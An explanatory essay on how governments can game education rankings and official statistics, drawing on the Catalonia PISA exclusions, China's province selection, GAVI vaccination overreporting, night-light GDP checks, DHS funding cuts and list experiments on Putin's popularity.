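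### Why coaching for particular items pays little

Suppose a ministry gets hold of ten test items, and coaching raises the share of pupils who answer them correctly from 50% to 90%. If every pupil took the same 40-item test containing all ten, the country's average score would rise by 10 percentage points. If each pupil instead got 40 items from a pool of 200, the average would rise by only 2 points, because each pupil would see an average of two leaked items.

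PISA's statisticians might also detect the leak, because the ministry's pupils would do far better on the ten leaked items than their other answers predicted. The statisticians already look for items that are unusually easy or hard in one country, because a bad translation produces the same pattern. They can then estimate a separate difficulty for that item in that country, which removes most of the advantage. This check fails if the ministry has most of the pool, because there would be too few answers to unleaked items for comparison.

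Secrecy does not prevent a government from training pupils in the style of the test, because teachers can use the published items and the descriptions of what PISA measures. It is hard to tell from the scores whether pupils have learned to read a graph carefully, which would be a real improvement, or have only learned where PISA questions tend to put the relevant number.

Sampling makes such training easier, because officials know before the test which schools are in the sample. In Catalonia there were only 51. Officials could send extra teachers to those schools or just persuade the pupils to try hard. Persuasion alone could raise a country's score, because PISA has no consequences for the pupils who take it and their effort varies. The OECD reports that "hasty reading", in which pupils read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

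### Odd answers in Spain and Kazakhstan

In November 2019, two weeks before it published the results of PISA 2018, the OECD announced that it would withhold Spain's reading scores. The reading test included a short section in which pupils had to decide quickly whether simple sentences made sense. Some Spanish pupils had answered more than 20 of these questions in under 25 seconds, giving the same answer each time, so their scores on this section did not reflect how well they could read.

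The OECD later found a likely cause. Some Spanish regions had moved important exams for pupils of the same age forward to the end of the PISA testing period, and some pupils had resented the extra test. The OECD published the scores in July 2020 with a warning about comparisons. Spain scored 477 points in reading, down from 496 in 2015.

The odd answers from Spain were not gaming, since they probably lowered the country's score. The OECD could detect them only because the computer had recorded how long each answer took. The same records could help to identify a teacher who gave pupils the answers, if those pupils solved hard items correctly in a few seconds, but not a school that had kept its weakest pupils at home.

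The OECD also checks how PISA answers are marked. Computers can mark multiple-choice answers, but people in each country mark many of the written ones. In 2015 the OECD found that Kazakhstan's markers had been too lenient. It dropped the answers they had marked from the country's results and warned that the remaining results might not be comparable with other countries' results. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) include rules on recruiting and training markers and on monitors' visits to test sessions.

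### From a pupil's answers to a country's score

A two-hour test gives only a rough idea of what one pupil can do, so PISA doesn't give pupils a single score. Its statisticians work out the range of abilities that fits a pupil's answers and background, then draw ten values, called plausible values, from that range at random. They calculate the country's average ten times, once with each set of values, and publish the mean of the ten. The differences between the ten averages add to the margin of error, which is why PISA reports give a range of possible ranks for each country.

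Plausible values account for the items a pupil did not see, which works because the test design determined which items those were. They can't make up for pupils who were kept out of the test because someone expected them to do badly, since those pupils gave no answers from which to estimate their ability.

### Who chooses the pupils?

OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples* defines PISA's target population as pupils aged between about 15 years and 3 months and 16 years and 2 months who are enrolled in grade 7 or higher. TIMSS tests whole classes in a given grade, so a country could raise its score by making weak pupils repeat a year before they reach that grade. PISA's age-based definition avoids this problem, but a country can still score higher if weak pupils leave school before they are 15. The OECD publishes the share of 15-year-olds who are enrolled, so readers can at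 least check for this.

A government does not choose which of its schools and pupils are tested. Ara's *How was it decided which students did not take the PISA tests?* (2026) describes the procedure in Spain. The regions give the education ministry a list of all schools with pupils of the right age, except special schools. A company working for the OECD draws a sample of schools from this list. The chosen schools then list their eligible pupils and mark those with special educational needs, and another OECD contractor draws the pupils at random.

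This makes it hard to fill the sample with good schools. But some schools and pupils may still not take part, so PISA sets minimum response rates. At least 85% of the schools first drawn should take part, or a somewhat higher share after similar schools replace those that refused. At least 80% of the pupils chosen in the participating schools should sit the test. Countries that fall short have to show that the missing schools or pupils do not distort the result.

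In England, for example, the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment's *PISA 2025* (2026), the national report on the test, found that the 183 participating schools were very similar to English schools as a whole. Within those schools, the pupils who did not respond were slightly more likely to have been eligible for free school meals and to receive support for special needs. This kind of comparison covers only recorded characteristics, so it can't show how the absent pupils would have scored.

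PISA also allows schools to exclude some pupils for a physical disability, for a cognitive, behavioural or emotional difficulty, or because they barely know the language of the test. School staff must judge whether each of these pupils could take the test, and a diagnosis alone is not enough to exclude one. Because staff make this decision, the contractors' random draw does not prevent hand-picking at this stage. Exclusions may not exceed 5% of a country's or region's pupils.

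### How Catalonia lost 591 pupils

The contractor drew 2,545 pupils from 51 Catalan schools for the PISA tests, which ran from 31 March to 16 May 2025. The schools excluded 591 of them (23.2%), and nobody had to approve the exclusions before the test. According to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026), six of the excluded pupils had a physical disability, 92 did not know the language well enough, and 493 had a cognitive, behavioural or emotional difficulty.

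According to calculations in Nació's *L'absentisme va provocar que més alumnes quedessin fora de PISA*, based on internal figures that a teacher obtained from the education department, another 172 pupils were absent, so only about 1,780 took the test. This is about 91% of the pupils who had not been excluded, comfortably above the minimum response rate. In one school, 31 of the 53 chosen pupils were excluded and three were absent, which left 19. Six schools excluded more than 20 pupils each.

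The 5% limit applies to the whole sample, but each school decided which of its own pupils to exclude without knowing what the others were doing. In a sample of 53 pupils, 5% is fewer than three. Nació found that the department's 37-page instructions explained the grounds for exclusion but did not mention the limit. La Voz de Galicia's *Primer cese en la Generalitat de Illa por el escándalo de PISA* (2026) reports that only five of the 51 schools stayed within 5%.

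The company that ran the test for the OECD noticed the problem while there was still time to correct it. According to El Periódico's *La exclusión irregular del alumnado con dificultades de las pruebas PISA 2025* (2026), Spain's national evaluation institute warned the Catalan evaluation council seven times in April 2025, but the council did nothing. Spain's education ministry says the warnings stayed among technical staff and that it learned how serious the consequences were only in March 2026, when the OECD presented its results, according to Ara's *The Spanish government warned a year ago that too many Catalan students* (2026). The public heard about the problem on 24 July.

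The OECD left Catalonia's scores out of its international reports. The Spanish ministry published them separately in its national report, with a warning not to compare them with those of other regions or years.

### How far can exclusions lift an average?

How much exclusions raise the average score depends on how many pupils are left out and how weak they are. If the tested pupils scored 100 points more than the excluded pupils would have, an exclusion rate of 23.2% raises the average by 0.232 × 100, or about 23 points. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly one year of schooling.

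Nobody knows how the excluded pupils would have done, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 100 points, close to PISA's original scale. If schools exclude a share $e$ of their pupils, the average rises by

$$\text{lift} = \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-e}$$

Here $z$ is the point below which a share $e$ of a standard normal distribution lies, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at that point. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the schools' choices follow the pupils' ability. It is 1 if schools exclude exactly the weakest pupils and 0 if they exclude pupils at random.

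| Exclusion rate | Lift if $\rho$ = 0.5 | Lift if $\rho$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (PISA's limit) | 5 points | 11 points |
| 11% (Denmark, 2022) | 11 points | 21 points |
| 13% (Murcia, 2025) | 12 points | 24 points |
| 23.2% (Catalonia, 2025) | 20 points | 40 points |

By this calculation, Catalonia gained between 14 and 29 points over a region that used its full 5% exclusion allowance. The published scores allow a rough comparison. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reports that Catalonia rose by 11 points in reading, 5 in mathematics and 25 in science between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, the average of OECD countries with comparable data fell by 14, 10 and 3 points, according to the English national report. If Catalonia would otherwise have followed that average, the exclusions added about 25 points in reading, 15 in mathematics and 28 in science.

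These estimates fit the calculated range well, but some of the agreement may be luck, because Catalan schools could have done better or worse than the average for other reasons. The Catalan press was surprised that the invalid scores were not higher. Ara's *The PISA of the Catalonia that does not exist* (2026) pointed out that mathematics scores rose only five points. But that rise is more notable when other countries' scores are falling. In reading and science, the invalid scores would have put Catalonia first among the Spanish regions.

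### Mistake or manipulation?

Catalonia's education department denies any manipulation. El Periódico's *Una "incidencia técnica" en las pruebas PISA 2025 en Catalunya* (2026) reports that the department suggested schools had confused PISA with a regional test for the same age group, held on 10 and 11 April under different exclusion rules. The department's own figures are consistent with this explanation. About 20% of pupils in the 51 PISA schools were also exempt from the regional test, according to Nació's *Educació va mantenir un criteri alt d'exclusió d'alumnes*.

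The same figures have made some people in Catalan education more suspicious, because they suggest that the department routinely left out a fifth of the pupils. Nació also quotes Francesc Pedró, an education researcher who worked with the OECD for more than a decade. He would have expected most exclusions to involve pupils who had just arrived in the country and did not know the language, but they made up less than a sixth of exclusions.

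Catalan officials had a motive to influence which pupils were tested. Catalonia's 2022 results were its worst ever, and the department at first blamed the OECD for testing too many migrant pupils, but withdrew the claim a day later. Nació's *Totes les víctimes que s'han cobrat les proves PISA a la conselleria* recounts that in January 2024 the minister dismissed the head of the evaluation council, partly because of the results and partly because of that explanation. The people who ran the next test therefore knew that they could lose their jobs over a bad result, and that the choice of pupils affected the result.

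The Catalan education department investigated itself and blamed mistakes in interpretation, supervision and passing on information. *Niubó destitueix la número 2 i obre tres expedients pel fiasco* (López, 2026) reports that the inquiry recommended disciplinary proceedings against two civil servants and a senior official, and that the allegation of negligence rests on the seven ignored warnings. The education minister, Esther Niubó, also dismissed her deputy. On 3 December 2026 the Catalan parliament called for its own commission of inquiry (Europa Press, *El Parlament reclama una comisión de investigación sobre la exclusión de Catalunya*, 2026).

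On the evidence so far, carelessness seems more likely than a plan to raise the score. A plan would have needed the cooperation of dozens of schools, and an exclusion rate of 23% was almost certain to attract attention. The seven warnings are harder to explain as carelessness. Someone who learns that weak pupils are missing, and who expects to be judged on the result, has little reason to put them back quickly. Such a delay would not require an order to exclude pupils, and no document would record it.

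The department has since introduced a protocol for preventing and handling test irregularities. It would be simpler for the contractor to keep a running total of exclusions and refuse to close the test in any region where they exceed 5% until someone has reviewed them. In Catalonia, the first warnings arrived weeks before the tests were due to end.

### What the OECD flags and what it rejects

The PISA Adjudication Group, made up of a technical advisory group and a sampling referee, reviews the quality of each country's data. The OECD says the Adjudication Group assessed the 2025 data in February 2026. If it finds problems, it can recommend publishing a result with a warning or leaving it out, but by then the pupils are too old to be tested again.

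In practice, warnings are much more common than rejections. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* lists six countries that missed at least one sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. All six kept their scores. Too few American schools had responded, and the OECD warned that it could not rule out bias or tell its likely direction. Chalkbeat (2026), an American education news site, reports that only Albania's results carried a similar degree of uncertainty.

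Sixteen countries exceeded the exclusion limit in 2022, according to Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026). Apart from Ukraine, which was at war, Denmark had the highest rate, at 11%. More Danish pupils had been diagnosed with dyslexia than before, and PISA could not accommodate the electronic reading aids they used. In Latvia many pupils were studying remotely. Nobody could establish why Sweden had excluded 7.4%. The OECD kept all these countries in the report, partly because the pandemic had made testing difficult.

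The OECD did reject Malaysia's 2015 result, leaving the country out of its main comparisons, because only 51% of the schools first drawn for the sample took part, when 85% was required. Some Malaysians suspected that the schools had been hand-picked. The country scored 446 in mathematics that year and 440 in 2018, when its sample met the standards, so the rejected result may not have been far wrong. The OECD was still right to reject it, because it could not have known that at the time.

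Governments have some room to game PISA because the OECD doesn't reject results as soon as exclusions pass the limit. Murcia, another Spanish region, excluded 13% of its pupils in 2025, and the OECD published its results with a note that they might be too high. By the calculation above, those exclusions could have added 12 to 24 points to its scores. A government that wanted to game PISA would do better to copy Murcia's exclusion rate than Catalonia's, because Catalonia lost the whole gain when the OECD rejected its scores. There is no evidence that Murcia's high rate was deliberate.

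The OECD could reduce this advantage by publishing an adjusted score next to the original. For example, it could assume that the pupils excluded beyond 5% would have scored as low as the weakest tenth of those tested. Schools with a good reason to exclude many pupils might find this unfair, but they could respond by showing how similar pupils did on national tests.

### Four provinces that stand for China

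A country can also choose which of its regions take part. Shanghai represented mainland China in PISA in 2009 and 2012. Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined it in 2015, and Zhejiang replaced Guangdong in 2018. The science score rose from 518 in 2015 to 590 in 2018, a gain equal to more than three years of schooling by the OECD's measure. Schools can hardly have improved that much in three years, so most of the rise probably came from the change of provinces.

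Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang took part again in 2025 and came first in science with 597 points, 37 ahead of Singapore. They are among the richest parts of China and have about 180 million inhabitants, roughly 13% of the country's population. Even a random sample of their pupils with no exclusions would not measure how schools in the poorer provinces perform.

The OECD names the four provinces in its tables, just as it notes that the 2025 results for Lebanon leave out two governorates affected by war. But a newspaper or another index that reuses the figure can easily leave the names out. If pupils in the rest of China scored 482, the OECD average, the national score would be about 497 (0.13 × 597 + 0.87 × 482), or 100 points below the four provinces' score. Nobody outside China can check whether 482 is a good guess, because the other provinces have no published PISA scores of their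 own.

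## Can independent measurement catch false official figures?

An independent check is a second measurement of the same quantity from a source that the rated government does not control. For example, a health ministry reports how many children its clinics have vaccinated, and interviewers can ask mothers whether their children were vaccinated. B-READY's firm surveys use this idea, as does the comparison of Argentina's inflation index with those of Rosario and Santa Fe. Outsiders have a second source for many official figures, but not for the test results of China's poorer provinces.

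### Why a gap alone proves little

Two honest measurements rarely agree exactly. If $R_t$ is the reported figure in year $t$ and $S_t$ the independent one, the gap between them has three parts:

$$R_t - S_t = d + m_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $d$ is a lasting difference in method, $m_t$ is exaggeration and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance error. One year's gap can't separate $d$ from $m_t$. If the methods stay the same, comparing two years removes $d$:

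$$(R_2 - S_2) - (R_1 - S_1) = (m_2 - m_1) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

Researchers look for a time when reporting a higher figure began to bring money or prestige. If the gap between official figures and independent measurements widened then, and only where the reward applied, exaggeration becomes a likely explanation.

### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000, GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) used household surveys to estimate how many children had received all three doses in 193 countries between 1986 and 2006. They found that the gap between official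 and survey figures was larger where GAVI's payments were in place, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time.

Across the 51 countries that received GAVI payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. GAVI paid out $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, a study by researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, lists 39 countries that overstated their increase, 16 of them by more than a factor of two, and eight that understated it. Honest mistakes should be split more evenly between overstatement and understatement.

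But official figures were already too high before GAVI paid anyone. When GAVI started, official coverage worldwide was 81% and survey coverage was 69%, a gap of 12 points. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, a gap of 16 points. Lim and colleagues also found substantial gaps during an earlier target-based campaign for universal childhood immunisation. GAVI's payments can explain why the gap widened, but not the initial 12 points.

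### Is the gap more than chance?

A standard test divides the gap by its likely chance error:

$$z = \frac{R - S}{\sqrt{s_R^2 + s_S^2}}$$

$s_R$ and $s_S$ are the standard errors of the two figures. If both figures measure the same thing without bias, $z$ falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Lim and colleagues estimate 7.4 million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. That interval is about 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so the standard error $s_S$ is 3.5 / 3.92, or 0.89 million. The official figure is a count, so it has no sampling error. The gap of 6.5 million between the two figures gives a $z$ of 7.3, far beyond what chance in the surveys could produce.

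The calculation also leaves out clinics' recording mistakes. To bring $z$ down to 1.96, the official total would need a standard error of about 3.2 million children, or 23% of the total. Random mistakes in many clinics would mostly cancel out, so an error this large would need a cause that pushed many records in the same direction. That cause could be pressure from superiors or just a badly designed form.

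The same test is much weaker for one country. Suppose a ministry reports 65% coverage and a survey of 800 children finds 62%. The survey's standard error is about 1.7 points for a simple random sample, and perhaps 2.4 because interviewers visit children in clusters of neighbouring homes. The 3-point gap therefore has a $z$ of only 1.2. It would have to reach almost 5 points to be statistically significant, and an increase in the gap from one such survey to the next would have to reach almost 7.

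This matters because most exaggerations may be small. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman report in *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* (Center for Global Development) that GAVI's offer led 41 African countries to overstate their coverage by an average of 5%, or about 3 points in this example. If all 41 had surveys like the one above, the standard error of the average gap would be only 0.4 points, so the exaggeration would be obvious. Researchers can therefore show that governments as a group inflate a figure without being able to show that any particular government does.

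### Did GAVI's payments cause the exaggeration?

In the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), Stephen Lim was cautious about the causes, mentioning incomplete records in health centres and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. He was more confident that the gaps began to widen when GAVI's funding arrived.

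A commentary from the Center for Global Development objected that the study drew on almost 200 surveys but tested only one explanation for the gap, whether a country had an agreement with GAVI. The objection is fair, though Lim and colleagues did allow for differences between countries that stay constant over time. Something else that changed in the same countries in the same years, such as a new system of clinic records, could still explain the gap.

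GAVI froze the reward payments in response, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). The payments may still have funded real vaccinations as well as falsely reported ones. The later study *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis with survey data because of doubts about official figures. It estimated that coverage with this vaccine rose by 8.2 percentage points in the countries eligible for GAVI's help (95% interval 2.5 to 14.0). A second commentary from the Center for Global Development had warned against using the 2008 study as an argument against paying for results. GAVI's mistake was probably to base payments on figures that the recipients supplied.

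### Who misleads whom?

False national figures can originate below the national government. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) argues that governments misled donors about vaccination, but that schools misled governments about enrolment.

One study compared official enrolment with 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. Enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points, or about a third, more in the official data than in the surveys. The study found no such bias outside Africa. According to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*, the official figures were too high in 15 of the 21 countries.

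The way governments paid for schools may explain why official enrolment exceeded survey figures. Several countries abolished school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead. A head teacher who adds 20 invented names to the register then collects 20 extra grants. Before countries abolished fees, official enrolment was 2.4 points above the survey figure, and afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, the official and survey figures diverged when the grants began.

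Abolishing fees might also have widened the gap without anyone falsifying figures. Some families may have registered a child once it was free and then kept the child at home. The school register would include that child, but a survey of attendance would not. Inspectors could help distinguish absent children from invented ones by counting pupils on unannounced visits and then looking for the missing children at home.

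Who started the exaggeration matters to an index producer because it affects whether a government has a reason to want an independent count. A finance ministry that pays for invented pupils loses money, so it has its own reason to want one, while a government that collects $20 per child has a reason to avoid one.

### Lights that no ministry controls

Household surveys can't show how fast an economy is growing, but satellites photograph its lights every night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP) with growth in night-time light. In simplified form, the relationship is

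$$\text{reported growth} = \beta\,(1+\sigma a)\times \text{growth in light}$$

where $\beta$ converts light into output, $a$ is 0 for a full democracy and 1 for a full autocracy, and $\sigma$ is the extra growth that autocracies report for the same increase in light. If $\beta$ were 0.3, a country whose lights grew by 10% would report growth of 3% as a democracy. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy with the same lights would report about 4%.

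Overstated annual growth compounds over time. An economy that grows by 4% a year is 2.2 times as large after 20 years. If its government reports 5.4% each year, the official figures show it as 2.9 times as large.

Autocracies may differ from democracies in ways that affect light, such as having more heavy industry or bringing electricity to villages at a different pace. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an earlier version from April 2018, Martinez tested economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and none explained the pattern.

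The timing is harder to explain without manipulation. The excess was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Poor countries can lose aid by reporting too much income, so a government has a reason to keep its figures low until the country no longer qualifies. There is no obvious reason for the physical link between light and output to change when a country loses eligibility.

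The 35% figure is relative to democracies, which may also inflate their growth. If they do, autocracies inflate theirs by more than 35%. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) applied the same method to democracies and found that an overstatement of about 1% preceded a 0.5% rise in the share of voters intending to support the government.

However, *Averting statistical tragedies*, an opinion article in the Inquirer, cites a database from the IMF and the World Bank that shows no sign that low-income countries systematically manipulate their national accounts for political reasons. Both findings could be true, because Martinez sorted countries by type of government rather than by income, and the poorest governments may want to look poor to donors.

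The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* describes night-time light as largely immune to manipulation. That is true of the recordings, since no ministry runs the satellites, but a government could still manipulate the lights themselves. Light is a good check partly because nobody has yet had much reason to fake it. If a lender began to reward brightness, a government could install street lamps and leave them on all night.

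All these studies looked for false figures after governments had published them. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian (2023) studied whether closer measurement prevents false figures, using a Chinese reform that put survey teams in some counties. Earlier rural survey teams had gone to randomly chosen counties, and Nian used this random selection to check that the counties with teams were not already different from the others. The reform did not change who the local leaders were or how often they were replaced, so it seems to have worked by changing how officials behaved. The study is closer to a controlled test than most evidence on index design.

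### When the independent figure is wrong

Surveys of vaccination depend on a card that the family has kept or on what the mother remembers. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists surveys that reached very different results for the same country within a few years. The figures below are the percentages of children aged 12 to 23 months who had received all three doses. (Rounding explains the total for 2011.)

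| Survey | Shown by card | From memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria 2010, Expanded Programme on Immunization | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Nigeria 2011, UNICEF household survey | 26 | 18 | 45 |
| Nigeria 2013, Demographic and Health Survey | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| Pakistan 2012–13, Demographic and Health Survey | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| Pakistan 2013–14, Living Standards survey | 61 | 20 | 81 |

Nigeria's three surveys give similar figures for children with cards, so most of the disagreement comes from answers given from memory. An official claim of 65% would have looked modest compared with the first survey and far too high compared with the third. In Pakistan, the difference between surveys comes entirely from the cards.

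Six of the seven listed countries had a UNICEF survey or a Demographic and Health Survey, and also one under the name of the vaccination programme itself, the Expanded Programme on Immunization. Of these surveys, the programme's gave the highest figure in all six countries. Their years and methods differ, so this does not prove bias, but it is a reason to ask who organised a survey before calling it independent.

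Official vaccination coverage is usually the number of doses given divided by an estimate of the number of children. If an old census makes that estimate too low, coverage looks too high even when every clinic counts correctly. A survey avoids this problem because it calculates coverage from the children sampled, but it may miss families who live in dangerous areas or have no fixed home.

Governments can also obstruct an independent check. *A culture of mistrust*, in Batten Magazine, reports that researchers often meet mistrust from officials who fear that new findings will contradict official statistics. The public then can't see data that taxpayers paid for. A government may also shape a survey without hiding anything. India's latest National Family Health Survey reached nearly 679,000 households, but its factsheets cover 101 indicators, down from 131 in the previous round, according to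 Devpolicy Blog's *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (2026). The article defends the shorter list and argues that other data can fill the gaps, but researchers can't use a survey to check figures it no longer includes.

### Who pays for the check?

Much of the evidence on vaccination and child deaths in poor countries comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded for 40 years. The programme ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries. National statistical agencies collected and owned the data, so the surveys were never fully separate from the governments whose figures they helped to check. Their independence came largely from standard questionnaires, outside quality control and free access to the individual answers.

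In May 2024, ICF, the American company that runs the DHS, announced a new five-year contract from USAID (ICF 2024). The Trump administration cancelled it in early 2025. *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee (Abdel Ghany 2026) puts the contract's value at about $237 million and says the cancellation affected some 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. Researchers could not request data for new projects until June 2025, and some shared copies without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

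The DHS survived in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates grant comes to about $13 million a year, compared with $47 million a year under the cancelled contract, although other donors and the surveyed countries also pay for surveys. By May 2026 ICF had released six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Abdel Ghany reports that the emergency money supports interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries and that training, technical support and research on methods have stopped.

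No other source can easily replace the DHS, which supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five that the UN used in its 2024 population estimates for the least developed countries. A UN task force reports in *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025) that 39 of the Sustainable Development Goal indicators rely on the DHS to some degree. Of the 68 national statistical offices that answered its questions, 45 had lost funding since January 2025.

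Governments could pay for the surveys themselves, but they may not want to. The Center for Global Development argues that donors' surveys are high quality but often of limited use to governments, which need figures for every district and every year. *Evidence Based Policy or Policy Based Evidence?* compares such surveys to temporary clinics that a donor builds beside a broken health system without improving it. A ministry that paid for its own survey might use it more, but it would also have more control over the questions and the publication date.

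The UN task force plans to propose a long-term solution in March 2027. The US State Department has invited applications for work on population surveys and disease surveillance, but KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism* reports that the department had announced no awards by November 2026. Nobody has secured the programme's main funding beyond June 2028.

This uncertainty makes gaming more attractive even before any survey is discontinued. In the earlier example, a better score was worth 100 to the government, gaming cost 10 and the penalty was 50. If a survey is certain to take place and has a 70% chance of exposing a false figure, the government can expect to lose 15 by gaming. If the survey has only a 50% chance of being funded, the probability of detection falls to 35% and the government can expect to gain 37.5.

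## Can surveys find out what people think under authoritarian rule?

Household surveys can expose a false vaccination figure because a mother has little reason to lie to an interviewer about her child, but she may have good reason to lie about the president. People in an authoritarian state may suspect that their answers will reach the police, so they say they support a leader they want gone. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political opinion and expressing a safer one.

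Preference falsification gives governments a way to game any index that uses citizens' answers. Let $p$ be the share of people who really support the leader and $f$ the share of everyone else who claim to. A direct question then measures

$$D = p + f(1-p)$$

If 60% of people support the leader and a quarter of the rest lie and say they do, a survey shows 70% support. If the government then arrests some critics and the share of non-supporters who lie rises to half, even an honest pollster with a perfect sample would report 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

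Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only if four conditions hold. They have someone in mind who might judge or punish them, they think this person could find out what they said, they know which answer this person prefers, and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. Researchers can make it harder for anyone to find out what a particular person said, though they can't make a government less vindictive.

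### Counting statements instead of answering

In a list experiment, researchers divide the people in a survey into two random groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list with one sensitive statement added. Everyone says how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. Since chance alone decided who got the longer list, the difference between the average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

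$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y}_T - \bar{Y}_C, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}}$$

$\bar{Y}_T$ and $\bar{Y}_C$ are the average counts for the longer and shorter lists, $s_T^2$ and $s_C^2$ are the variances of the counts, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of people in each group. The estimate is correct if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change their answers to the other statements.

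This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose 2,000 people take part and half of them support the leader. With the spread of counts that Blair and colleagues found in past experiments, the variance is about 1.05 in the group that sees the sensitive statement and 0.75 in the group that doesn't, so the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. (Their own formula differs slightly and gives 4.1.) Asking the same people directly would give a standard error of only 1.1 points. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and about five sixths of the variance comes from the harmless statements.

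Despite this noise, a list experiment can come closer to the truth than a direct question if enough people lie. The typical error of a direct question combines its bias $b$ with its standard error, so with 2,000 people the list is better when

$$\sqrt{b^2 + 1.1^2} > 4.1$$

This holds when the bias exceeds 3.9 points. With 1,000 people, it has to exceed 5.6 points, according to the *Errata* to the 2020 article. Proving that people lie takes a larger bias. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with the same sample size, it would have to be about 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

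Blair and colleagues also compared direct and list answers in 264 experiments on many subjects. They found almost no difference for most forms of prejudice, but in 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes, direct questions put support 14.2 points higher on average than lists did. A gap that large would easily justify the lists' extra noise. However, it measures lying only if the lists were accurate, and later experiments in Russia cast doubt on that.

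### How popular was Putin?

In January 2015, about 1,600 Russians took part in a list experiment on support for Vladimir Putin. One group said how many of three other politicians they supported, and their answers averaged 1.11. The other group answered the same question with Putin added to the list, and their answers averaged 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported him, compared with 86% when asked directly. Three more experiments that year gave estimates of 79 or 80%. The researchers concluded that most of his support was genuine.

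The same team repeated the experiment several times between November 2020 and June 2022. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) that estimates of Putin's support in 2020 and 2021 were 9 to 23 points lower from the list experiments than from direct questions. Taken at face value, this would mean that fewer than half of Russians supported him in early 2021.

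The team had also run placebo experiments, adding the name of someone Russians could presumably praise or reject without fear. The names were the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate. If the list still gives a lower figure than the direct question for these men, the method is probably the cause, not fear. The table shows some of the results.

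| Person and date | Direct question | List experiment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

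It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were pretending to admire Castro. Frye and colleagues attribute the gap to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. Subtracting the placebo's gap from Putin's gives a rough estimate of how much was due to lying:

$$\text{falsification} = (D - L)_{\text{Putin}} - (D - L)_{\text{Castro}}$$

Here $D$ is the direct figure and $L$ is the list figure. The result is 1 point for March 2021 and 7 points for June 2022. But the correction combines the noise of two list experiments. If the two gaps are independent, the margin of error on the 7 points is about 12 points either way, so the true figure could be anything from zero to almost 20.

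Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they don't claim to have proved it. Their results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny complicate this conclusion. In early 2021, just after his arrest, 20 to 22% of Russians said directly that they supported him, and the lists gave 15 to 23%. If deflation had taken 20 points off his list result too, his real support would have been close to 40%. Many Russians may well have hidden their support for a jailed opponent of the president, but it would be quite a coincidence if the lies and the deflation had cancelled out almost exactly.

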